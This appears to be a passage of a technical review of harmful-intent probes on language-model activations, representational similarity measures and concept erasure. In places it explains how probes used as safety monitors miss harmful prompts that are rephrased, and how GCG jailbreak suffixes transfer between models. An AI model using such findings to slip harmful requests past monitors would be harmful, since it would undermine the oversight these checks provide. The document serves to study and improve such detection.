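The content was the same in both cells of the bottom row, so the difference between them shows that phrasing had a large effect. Content also had some effect, since replacing it cut the share flagged by roughly 20 to 35 percentage points in the left column. But the replacement removed alarming words as well as harm, and the loss of either could explain the drop. The best test of the claim that probes learn only surface patterns is the empty cell, which would show how they treat harmful prompts in new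 phrasing. If they failed to flag most of these prompts, phrasing would explain nearly everything, whereas if they still flagged them, they would have to be using something about the content.

The rewrites may also have been odd in ways unrelated to harm. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Rephrasing probably turned some of these prompts back into ordinary English, which could explain part of the recovery.

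Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes react to alarming vocabulary by using the harmless half of XSTest, which contains questions such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. The test had no comparison set of equally short questions without alarming words, so it is unclear how much of this was due to vocabulary. Probes can make the same kind of error on exchanges between a user and a chatbot. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes several probes that mistook a discussion of game strategy for harmful intent.

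### A probe can miss what the network represents

Wang and colleagues got similar results with other layers and other types of classifier, and concluded that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. However, they trained all of these probes on the same kind of data. If harm and phrasing always vary together in the training data, any classifier can learn to separate the prompts by phrasing.

The example of the four prompts shows how this can happen in a network that represents harm perfectly. Suppose that a probe learns from only two of them, the request to hot-wire a car set in a novel, at (1, 3), and the plain question about tyres, at (−1, −3). A support vector machine, the type of classifier Wang and colleagues used, looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Here it lies halfway between the two points, at right angles to the line that joins them. Up to scale, the probe therefore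 gives a prompt with goal $g$ and framing $f$ the score

$$s=g+3f$$

and flags it if $s$ is positive. The training prompts score 10 and −10. The question about tyres set in a novel, at (−1, 3), scores 8, so the probe flags it. The plain request to hot-wire a car, at (1, −3), scores −8 and passes. These are the two errors in the study: the probes flagged harmless prompts phrased like the harmful training data and passed harmful prompts phrased differently. Yet the first coordinate gives the goal of every prompt exactly.

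Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations on their main principal components and found that the harmful prompts overlapped with their harmless rewrites. They interpret this overlap as evidence that structure influences the representations more than meaning does. This fairly describes the largest directions of variance, but harm may lie along a smaller one. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured the angle between the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts and the first principal component of the harmless ones. The angle averaged 82 degrees across twelve small models. Only about 2% of the harm direction's squared length therefore lies along that component, so a plot along it would hide nearly all of the difference.

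Wang and colleagues also report evidence that models can recognise harm. When they asked three models directly whether each prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets. They therefore attribute the problem to the probes rather than to the models' comprehension. However, these were the original datasets, in which relying on alarming words would also give good results, and asking for a judgement may prompt a model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't. The steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues are stronger evidence that models represent harmfulness.

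### The source dataset as a confounder

If all of a dataset's prompts have the same label, a probe can exploit any cue that identifies the dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this problem with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones. Using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time.

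Fomin trained and tested probes in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation holds out a random fifth of the prompts, so the probe is trained on other prompts from every dataset in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains the probe on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. The AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996 by the first method and 0.912 by the second. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

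This is a better estimate of how a probe will do on new data, but the drop doesn't measure only reliance on dataset cues. A probe can also fail because the held-out dataset contains a kind of attack that the others lack. Pooling adds some error too, because the scores compared in the second method come from probes with different training data and may not share a scale. There was also a gap of 12.5 points in five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, so the problem wasn't confined to datasets with a single label.

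Fomin also looked for the cues themselves with a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the probe, 14 lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when one particular dataset was missing from training. Removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, since other features could take their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

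### Probes that transfer well

Llorente-Saguer obtained much better results on unfamiliar datasets. Final punctuation alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer first deleted it from every prompt. The probe was a direction fitted to 100 prompts from each dataset. Averaged over the twelve models, its AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98 for separating harmful prompts from HarmBench or JailbreakBench from harmless ones from Alpaca or XSTest.

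Llorente-Saguer's probes transferred much better than Wang and colleagues', which caught less than a third of HarmBench, but any of several differences between the studies could explain this. Llorente-Saguer measured ranking rather than accuracy at a fixed threshold, chose the best layer on validation data, and took the largest value of each coordinate over all tokens instead of the last token's activation. AdvBench and Alpaca are also both sets of instructions, which makes sentence type a less useful cue in training. The result shows that probes do not always transfer poorly, although harm benchmarks may share a style, and a probe could transfer between them by detecting that style.

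The text surrounding a request also affects how well probes detect malicious prompts. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on many datasets and tested them on nine that contained malicious prompts, excluding each from training when it was the test set. With no added text, AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 across three models. Adding an instruction to classify the user's message raised the average AUC by about 4 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3 on Gemma 4 12B and less than 1 on Qwen3.5 9B. Asking for the labels "A" or "B" without explaining them worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

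For each source of malicious prompts, David and Fomin also computed a direction in Gemma by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average activation on that source's prompts. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with a request to classify. A direction computed from one dataset can therefore be mostly specific to that dataset at one token position and mostly shared with other datasets at another. Reading every prompt at the same final token probably helped, because even adding an irrelevant sentence about the ocean improved transfer between sources in Gemma. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

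### What matched pairs add

A probe trained on all four prompts in the example learns the score $s=g$, because framing no longer helps it separate the labels. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts can have the same effect, but real pairs match only on the features their writers thought of, so the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the pairs match.

XSTest pairs harmful and harmless prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. Tsatsos trained probes on it using four base models, and tested them on types of prompt that were missing from training. The probes' AUCs were between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. The result is good evidence that the activations contain information about harm beyond the vocabulary. A learned habit of refusing is a less likely explanation,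 because base models have not yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where the classifier had an AUC of 0.64 and the weakest probe 0.67. The probes had learned something about harm but also about its appearance, since with their default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

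In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used 450 pairs of harmful requests and legitimate work on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Following Llorente-Saguer's general design, Schwarz fitted directions to AdvBench and Alpaca in five models and tested them without further training. The AUC was at least 0.996 for AdvBench against harmless XSTest prompts, but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 matched pairs.

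Schwarz's thresholds, set beforehand on AdvBench, caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. The two results are compatible because topic can raise or lower both scores in a pair. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 10 and 8 in one pair, and 5 and 3 in another. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless one at 8.

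The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. A false positive rate on XSTest therefore depends heavily on how the probe was built, and by itself is weak evidence about what the model represents. A low rate on XSTest also doesn't mean that a probe will avoid flagging legitimate work on dangerous subjects.

Schwarz then trained new probes on the matched pairs in three of the models. The probes had AUCs between 0.98 and 0.995 on held-out pairs, so the activations did contain enough information to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. But classifiers trained on the same pairs using counts of words or short character strings reached about 0.955. Language models had written the pairs, and the harmful and harmless requests still differed in wording even though their topics matched.

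Word-count classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, by contrast, did little better than chance on the pairs, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. The activation probes trained on the same data did clearly better, which suggests they had learned more than vocabulary. A stricter test would use pairs that a classifier counting single words can't tell apart because they contain exactly the same words, such as "Write a letter reporting my boss for threatening me" and "Write a letter threatening my boss for reporting me".

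## Can two models look alike because they were shown the same inputs?

Word counts alone can separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones in several standard datasets. Two networks that merely preserve differences in wording will therefore tend to arrange those prompts in similar ways, even if neither represents harm. When a study compares models by their representations of the same prompts, a high similarity score may come from the prompts and not from anything the models learned.

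### Comparing two tables

RSA and CKA both compare two networks by building a table for each one that records how similar each pair of inputs is in that network. They then score how well the two tables agree.

RSA usually fills the tables with distances, counts each pair of inputs once, and computes the correlation between the two lists, often by rank. Linear CKA, the most common version of CKA, uses dot products. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the activations of the two networks, the tables are $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$. Subtracting the mean activation from every row beforehand gives the centred tables $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and

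$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table read as one long vector.

The four prompts about hot-wiring and tyres show how one large feature can dominate the score. Suppose one network represents goal as ±1 and framing as ±3, as before. A second network also represents framing as ±3, but its other coordinate is ±1 for something arbitrary, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters, which we assume is unrelated to goal and framing. CKA multiplies a shared feature's variances in the two networks, so framing contributes 9 × 9 = 81 to the numerator and the other features contribute nothing. The denominator is 81 + 1 = 82, so the score is 0.99, although the networks agree only on framing. RSA with rank correlation gives 0.5, because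 ranks limit how much one large feature can add. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports a milder version of this difference in a comparison of responses to visual scenes. CKA gave more weight to a few dominant components than RSA did, though the two sets of scores still correlated at 0.91.

### Random networks that look alike

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed that a high similarity score can be misleading. They took a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and made two random networks from it by adding different random noise to every weight. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA similarity of 0.99. The original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should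 have had much more in common.

The first layer does little processing, and even random weights mostly keep similar pictures similar. Two pictures with nearly the same pixels get nearly the same activations in each network, so both tables reflect the similarities among the pictures. The 0.99 may be a fair measure of whether the two layers preserve the same information about the pictures, but not of whether the networks learned the same things.

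The correction by Cui and colleagues has four steps:

1. Build a third table, $K^0$, by applying the same similarity rule to the raw inputs.
2. For each network, find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits the network's table by least squares, and subtract it:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

3. Restore a valid kernel, meaning a table that some set of vectors could have produced as its dot products. Subtraction can leave a table with negative eigenvalues, which no such set could produce, so the method sets those to zero.
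4. Compute CKA on the two corrected tables.

For RSA, the tables contain squared Euclidean distances, and the third step is unnecessary because a rank correlation accepts any numbers.

The correction lowered the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order. In the four-prompt example, regressing out an input table based only on framing would remove framing from both networks and lower their CKA from 0.99 to 0.

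### Where the correction stops helping

Cui and colleagues then tested whether the corrected scores could distinguish trained networks from random ones. They trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 from scratch and compared each with the ImageNet network, one block of layers at a time. For a baseline, they made 50 random networks by either adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or shuffling them, and compared these networks with each other. A trained pair counted as detected if it scored above the 95% interval for random pairs. Each cell below gives the share of trained pairs detected, first against noisy networks and then against shuffled ones.

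| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 18%, 88% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| 3 | 0%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 8% |
| 4 | 0%, 28% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 4% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 6 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 7 and 8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

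The correction made the biggest difference to CKA in blocks 3 and 4, and to RSA in the first two blocks. It hardly helped either measure from block 5 onwards. In the last three blocks, trained pairs scored well below random ones with or without it. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of image. Another possible explanation is that the correction fails in those layers. We can't tell from this test which explanation is right, because nobody knows how similar the deep layers should be.

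The method assumes that a network's table is a multiple of the input table plus an unrelated remainder. Adding squares and higher powers of input similarity barely improved the fit, which supports the linear form, especially in shallow layers. But after many nonlinear layers, it may no longer be possible to subtract the influence of the inputs. Cui and colleagues therefore tried regressing out the previous layer's table instead. This raised CKA's detection rate against shuffled networks from 4% to 78% in block 5, but cut its rate against noisy networks from 100% to 42% in block 4. It also removes what earlier layers computed, so the comparison would largely exclude a feature that both networks compute early and carry forward.

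### What is input similarity for text?

Images have an obvious input table because their pixels are already numbers, but text does not. Cui and colleagues still applied their method to a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected fine-tuning on a language less like English to change the model more. The rank correlation between a language's closeness to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to its starting point was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. That is a large improvement, but it is based on the ranking of four languages over ten training runs, and they don't define the similarity between input sentences that they regressed out.

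To use the correction on prompts, an analyst has to define how similar two inputs are. A definition based on word overlap would remove shared vocabulary. Another option is to compare the vectors that a network assigns to tokens before its first layer. This fails at the last token of a chat template, where every prompt has the same marker and therefore the same vector, so the regression has nothing to remove. An embedding from a separate model would also remove topic and much of the meaning.

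Any of these choices can remove part of the property being studied. Two requests about explosives share words partly because they share a goal, so regressing out word overlap also removes some of the models' agreement about goals. This is acceptable if the claim is that two models agree on more than vocabulary, but a low corrected score is not evidence that they disagree about harm.

Another option is to choose inputs that differ in only some respects. Wu and Khosla (2026) did this with 16 language models in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*. The average RSA between models was 0.48 across 150 varied sentences, 0.50 within groups of sentences that had the same meaning but different wording and grammar, and 0.33 when the sentences shared a grammatical form but differed in content. Two models can therefore get a typical RSA score on inputs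 that all have the same meaning.

RSA responds to some differences in meaning, so wording isn't the whole explanation. Wu and Khosla also altered sentences for one model while leaving the other model's sentences intact. Changing logical scope, such as what a "not" applies to, reduced agreement more than changing the syntax or who did what to whom, even though the altered sentences kept many of their words.

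The models' representations were also much less similar among close neighbours than overall. On web text, the RSA score was about 0.53 over all pairs but about 0.10 over pairs in the smallest neighbourhoods, which covered 0.5% of the texts. A high overall score would therefore be poor evidence that two models place the same harmful requests closest together.

### Too few inputs

CKA can also be high when the inputs have nothing in common. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two independent sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 coordinates each. Their CKA was 0.976. Random vectors with so many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so the largest entries in each table are on the diagonal, where every input is compared with itself. Those entries are large in both tables whatever the networks do. For independent random vectors of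 this kind, the expected score is roughly

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{d+n}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, which gives 0.976 here. A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the rest, and it scored the same vectors at 0.001. Cui and colleagues used the ordinary version on only 20 pictures, so this bias may have contributed to both the 0.99 and the 0.95.

Debiasing doesn't remove the similarities among real inputs. Tang and colleagues gave 200 questions to seven language models, none derived from another, and found an average debiased CKA of 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the same architectures still averaged 0.46. Training evidently made the models more alike, but a good deal of similarity was there without it. Subtracting 0.46 from 0.69 wouldn't isolate the similarity due to training, because the two sources of similarity may not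 be additive.

Random networks don't provide a standard baseline either. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 and found a CKA of 0.81 to 0.82 with random weights but only 0.013 to 0.015 after training. In *The Platonic Defense* (2026), by contrast, trained models were 30 to 100 times more alike than random ones. An analyst therefore has to compute the baseline for the models, inputs and metric at hand.

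Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a different baseline. They leave both networks' activations unchanged but repeatedly shuffle which inputs are paired between them, and count a similarity score only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. When a study reports the best match over many pairs of layers, they also take the best match in each shuffle, because deeper models have more layer pairs and so more chances of a high score by chance. Earlier studies reported that image and text models become more similar to each other as they grow. With this baseline, that trend largely disappeared for overall measures such as CKA, but agreement on which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

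Shuffling controls for chance agreement, but not for the confounder that Cui and colleagues found. It breaks the link between the two networks' inputs, so the shuffled tables no longer share the similarities among the pictures. Two random ResNets would probably pass this test easily, because their unshuffled tables do share those similarities.

Low similarity scores can also mislead, as they did for networks trained on the same hard feature. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example in which four units respond to directions around a circle. Turning every unit's preferred direction by the same angle preserves all the information about the input, but it can change the dot product between the activations for two perpendicular directions from 0 to 0.5. Two equally good codes can therefore produce different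 tables of pairwise similarities.

### Similarity on harmful prompts

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) relies on such scores to study why some jailbreaks work on models other than the one they were designed for. The jailbreaks came from GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The study compared 20 language models by their middle-layer activations at the last token of harmful prompts, then checked whether strings designed for one model worked better on models more similar to it.

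Among pairs of models from the same family, the rank correlation between similarity and successful attack transfer was 0.91 for CKA and 0.74 for RSA. Among pairs from different families, it was −0.34 for CKA and −0.69 for RSA. Wertheizer and colleagues take the same-family result as a sign that a shared geometry of representations allows attacks to transfer.

The RSA scores show that giving two models the same prompts isn't enough to make them look alike. Mistral-7B and its relatives scored at least 0.80 with each other but only about 0.1 with the Llama family. But the high scores within a family don't show that its members handle harm in the same way, because models with a common origin may be similar on almost any text. Comparing the same models on harmless requests about the same topics would show whether the similarity is specific to harmful prompts.

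The CKA scores probably also depend on a few large directions. Every pair in the Mistral family had a CKA that rounded to 1.00, even pairs with an RSA near 0.80. CKA exceeded RSA by even more for the two invented networks that agreed only on framing. Removing the leading principal components and recomputing the scores would test this. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removes them before using RSA to compare language models with brain recordings.

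The correlation of 0.91 may mostly reflect a difference between families. It covers 26 pairs, 15 of them from the Mistral family. Averaged over both directions of attack, the strings transferred about 30% of the time or more in every Mistral pair and less than 20% of the time in every other pair. If the Mistral pairs also had the 15 highest CKA scores, as the reported ranges roughly suggest, the rank correlation would be about 0.73 even with no relation between similarity and transfer within each family. Wertheizer and colleagues also left out one Mistral relative, Hermes-2, because attacks transferred from it much better than to it. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.78, and excluding a model because of its transfer results makes the 0.91 less convincing.

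Some models were easy to attack even with strings designed for a dissimilar model. NeuralChat, another Mistral relative, had an RSA score of 0.96 with Mistral-7B and 0.09 with Llama-2. Strings designed for either model worked on NeuralChat 72% of the time.

Regressing out word overlap would show how much of the similarity on harmful prompts goes beyond shared vocabulary, and could change which pairs of models count as most alike. It wouldn't remove the effects of common origin or of some targets being easy to attack. To address those, researchers could attack a single target model with strings developed on several of its relatives, adjusting for how well each string works on its own source model. If strings from the more similar relatives still worked better, similarity would be a more plausible explanation for the transfer.

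## Can a known nuisance be removed from the embeddings?

The correction for input similarity changes a table of similarities, not the vectors. An analyst who has a label for the nuisance, such as the language or source of each text, can instead change the vectors so that the nuisance has much less effect on the distances between them. Researchers call this concept erasure. It works well on collections of documents in several languages or from several sources, but on the usual collections of harmful and harmless prompts it can also erase harmfulness.

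### Where the nuisance enters a similarity score

Fan and colleagues start from a simple model of an embedding:

$$x=B_z z+B_c c+B_u u+\varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is the content of interest, such as topic, $c$ stands for the confounders that the analyst has labels for, $u$ for the confounders that nobody recorded, and $\varepsilon$ for noise. The matrices $B_z$, $B_c$ and $B_u$ determine how strongly each part shows up in the coordinates. All the parts have a mean of zero, and the model assumes that they are uncorrelated. The dot product of two embeddings, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length one, is then

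$$x_1\cdot x_2=(B_z z_1)\cdot(B_z z_2)+(B_c c_1)\cdot(B_c c_2)+(B_u u_1)\cdot(B_u u_2)+\text{mixed terms}$$

The analyst wants only the content term, $(B_z z_1)\cdot(B_z z_2)$. Mixed terms, such as the content of one document times the source of the other, can raise or lower a single score but average out over many pairs. The term for recorded confounders has a more systematic effect. It is positive whenever two documents share a source, because it then equals the squared length of $B_c c$. With two equally common sources, it is negative by the same amount whenever the sources differ.

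In the four-prompt example, framing adds 9 or −9 to the dot product and the goal adds only 1 or −1, so cosine similarity rated prompts with the same framing as more alike.

Training an embedding model can enlarge the source term. It pulls matching texts together and pushes apart the other texts in the same batch, and developers often fill each batch from a single source. Fan and colleagues point out that different sources may then end up in different regions of the space, especially if the training data contain few matches between sources.

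### How LEACE works

To remove the source term, Fan and colleagues use a method that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, call least-squares concept erasure. It has four steps:

1. Whiten the embeddings: subtract their mean $\mu$ and multiply by $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Every direction then has a variance of one, as in Mahalanobis distance.
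2. Compute the covariance between each whitened coordinate and the nuisance label. If the label has two values, this gives a single direction, which runs from the mean of one group to the mean of the other. A label with $k$ values gives at most $k-1$ directions.
3. Remove each embedding's component along these directions.
4. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

In one formula, where $P$ is the projection onto the directions from step 2,

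$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}P\,W(x-\mu)$$

For the four prompts, whitening turns the embeddings $(\pm1,\pm3)$ into $(\pm1,\pm1)$. Their covariance with framing is then $(0,1)$, so step 3 sets the second coordinate to zero. Undoing the whitening gives $(\pm1,0)$, which retains only the goal. Unlike standardisation, LEACE works just as well if framing lies along a diagonal.

Belrose and colleagues proved that after this step, no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the eraser. They call this property linear guardedness, and it holds exactly when every group has the same mean. This is because a linear classifier's average loss can't be lower than it would be if each input were replaced by its group's mean. If all the groups have the same mean, the replaced inputs are identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

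Many erasers can make the class means equal, because this only requires sending certain directions to zero. LEACE uses whitening to find the one that moves the embeddings least on average, which limits the damage to other features. When gender was erased from the embeddings of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another experiment, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a small language model's embeddings to hide 18 parts of speech. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it used, removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the parts of speech.

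### Results on documents

Fan and colleagues tested LEACE on ten embedding models. In one experiment, they pooled summaries of Swiss court decisions in two languages and searched for each summary's counterpart in the other language. For German and Italian, erasing the language from E5-large, a multilingual model, raised recall@1 (the share of searches in which the counterpart is the nearest neighbour) from 0.18 to 0.83. With MiniLM, a small model that isn't multilingual, recall@1 rose only from 0.003 to 0.023. Erasing the language can only uncover shared meaning that the model already represents.

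They also used k-means to cluster 2,613 summaries of congressional bills and newspaper articles into 21 groups, and compared the groups with 21 topics assigned by hand. Purity is roughly the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. With MiniLM, it rose from 0.346 to 0.507 after they erased the source, so about half the documents still didn't match the main topic of their cluster. When they used executive orders instead of bills, purity with E5-small barely changed, from 0.289 to 0.290.

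The gains were larger when the nuisance was more prominent. Across the document-matching experiments, the share of variance along the first principal component correlated at 0.79 with the percentage improvement in Recall@1. That fits the decomposition, since removing the confounder term can't help much if the term is small. LEACE didn't help on English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which contributed only a few texts.

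To check for side effects, Fan and colleagues applied erasers fitted on bills and news, or on court summaries, to other benchmarks of search and text similarity. Most scores changed by less than 0.01, so the erased directions contained little information relevant to those benchmarks. This is weaker evidence about the documents used to fit the eraser. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that source and content may be correlated in those documents, and that the projection may therefore remove some content too.

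Deleting the first principal component did far worse on the same benchmarks. On one legal search task, it cut MiniLM's score from 0.864 to under 0.02. Losing one direction out of 384 shouldn't do that much damage, and a later study found that removing a few components usually had little effect on other tasks. The drop may therefore be due more to how the component was deleted than to which direction was chosen.

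### Erasing without labels

Nobody may have recorded where each text came from. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, compared three ways to erase a nuisance using only the embeddings:

- PCA: remove the first principal component.
- K-means: cluster the embeddings and give LEACE the cluster numbers as if they were source labels. This resembles cluster normalisation.
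- Sparse autoencoder: train one on the embeddings, pick the 32 features whose activity best predicts the k-means clusters, and have LEACE remove linear information about the embeddings' positions along those features' directions.

They fitted each eraser on part of a collection and tested it on the rest. The table shows the results with E5-small on SwiLTra (Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian) and SCOTUS (summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources). The AUCs are for classifiers newly trained to identify the language or source. Recall@10 is the share of searches that return the matching document among the ten nearest neighbours.

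| Erasure | SwiLTra: linear AUC | SwiLTra: nonlinear AUC | SwiLTra: Recall@10 | SCOTUS: linear AUC | SCOTUS: nonlinear AUC | SCOTUS: Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.492 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.626 |
| PCA | 0.906 | 0.997 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.979 | 0.721 |
| K-means | 0.577 | 0.924 | 0.969 | 0.699 | 0.905 | 0.787 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.615 | 0.838 | 0.916 | 0.727 | 0.803 | 0.770 |
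| LEACE with true labels | 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.615 | 0.880 | 0.800 |

On SwiLTra, k-means labels worked as well as the true labels because the clusters matched the languages, so LEACE computed the same transformation from either set. On SCOTUS, the clusters matched the sources less closely. The linear AUC varied much more between runs than it did with true labels, probably because the clustering found the sources in some runs and missed them in others. Even with true labels, the linear AUC stayed above 0.5 because LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it.

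Kiepura and colleagues identify two causes of failure, one of which is removing too few directions. The means of three languages generally differ along two directions, so deleting a single component can't make them equal. On SwiLTra, deleting a second component lowered the linear AUC from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised Recall@10 from 0.897 to 0.968.

The other cause is that the clusters or components follow something other than the nuisance. With MiniLM on SCOTUS, the k-means clusters were almost unrelated to the source, so the linear AUC after erasure was 0.950, compared with 0.611 using true labels. Deleting more components is a poor remedy here because the largest components mostly carry other information.

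The SwiLTra results also show that a nuisance can remain easy to detect after it has stopped dominating distances. Removing one component nearly doubled Recall@10, but a linear classifier could still identify the language with an AUC of 0.906. That may be good enough for an analyst who wants better clusters, but not for someone who needs to hide a patient's sex or ethnicity. For that purpose, the relevant test of an eraser is what a classifier can still recover.

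### What equal means leave behind

Nonlinear classifiers recovered much more of the nuisance information than linear ones. After LEACE with true labels, a small neural network still identified the language in SwiLTra with an AUC of 0.923 and the source in SCOTUS with an AUC of 0.880. This is possible because LEACE makes the groups' means equal, but the groups can still differ in spread or shape. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a nonlinear boundary still separates two groups after LEACE.

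If two groups have equal means and total variances $V_A$ and $V_B$, the average squared distance between a member of one and a member of the other is $V_A+V_B$. This is halfway between the average squared distances within the groups, $2V_A$ and $2V_B$. Equal means therefore remove, on average, the extra squared distance between members of different groups.

Clusters can still reflect the nuisance after erasure. Suppose that the erased embeddings of German texts gather tightly around $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and those of French texts around $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Both languages have a mean of zero, and no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. But k-means with four clusters separates the languages perfectly, and nearly every text's nearest neighbour is in its own language. This problem was much milder in the real embeddings, since Recall@10 on SwiLTra reached 0.969 with the nonlinear information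 still there.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method that aims to prevent nonlinear classifiers, as well as linear ones, from recovering the erased concept, and tracks how much useful information is lost during erasure. For clustering or search, it seems sensible to check first whether the leftover information about the nuisance affects the results.

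### When the source gives away the label

Suppose an analyst takes harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, worries that the clusters reflect the datasets' styles, and uses LEACE to erase the dataset label. Every AdvBench prompt is harmful and every Alpaca prompt is harmless, so the dataset label is identical to the harm label. LEACE equalizes the mean embeddings of the two datasets, which are also the means of the harmful and harmless prompts. No linear classifier can then detect harm in the data used to fit the eraser, even if the network represented harm perfectly.

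Adding more datasets doesn't help if each one is entirely harmful or entirely harmless. The mean of each class is a weighted average of the means of its datasets, so once erasing the source has given every dataset the same mean, the two classes have the same mean too. Such collections are still common. *INSEP* (2026) proposes a defence against tampering with a model's refusals, and its final training data combines harmful prompts from AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. *INSEP* doesn't erase the source, but doing so on this data would remove the linear signal for harm.

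The harmful cluster would disappear after erasure whether it had reflected only the dataset or only harm, so the result could easily mislead an analyst into concluding that it had only reflected the dataset. With only the fictional request to hot-wire a car, at $(1,3)$, and the plain question about tyres, at $(-1,-3)$, we know that the two differ by $(2,6)$ but can't tell how much of that is due to goal and how much to framing. Using a different eraser wouldn't help, because the data don't contain that information.

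### When they overlap only partly

A few prompts that break the pattern make the two features separable, but plain LEACE still handles them badly. For example, in a set of 100 prompts where the framing usually matches the goal (correlation 0.8), LEACE moves a prompt with goal $g$ and framing $f$, both ±1, to $(g-0.8f,\,0)$.

| Prompt | Number | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wiring, in a novel | 45 | (1, 3) | (0.2, 0) |
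| Tyres, plain question | 45 | (−1, −3) | (−0.2, 0) |
| Hot-wiring, plain question | 5 | (1, −3) | (1.8, 0) |
| Tyres, in a novel | 5 | (−1, 3) | (−1.8, 0) |

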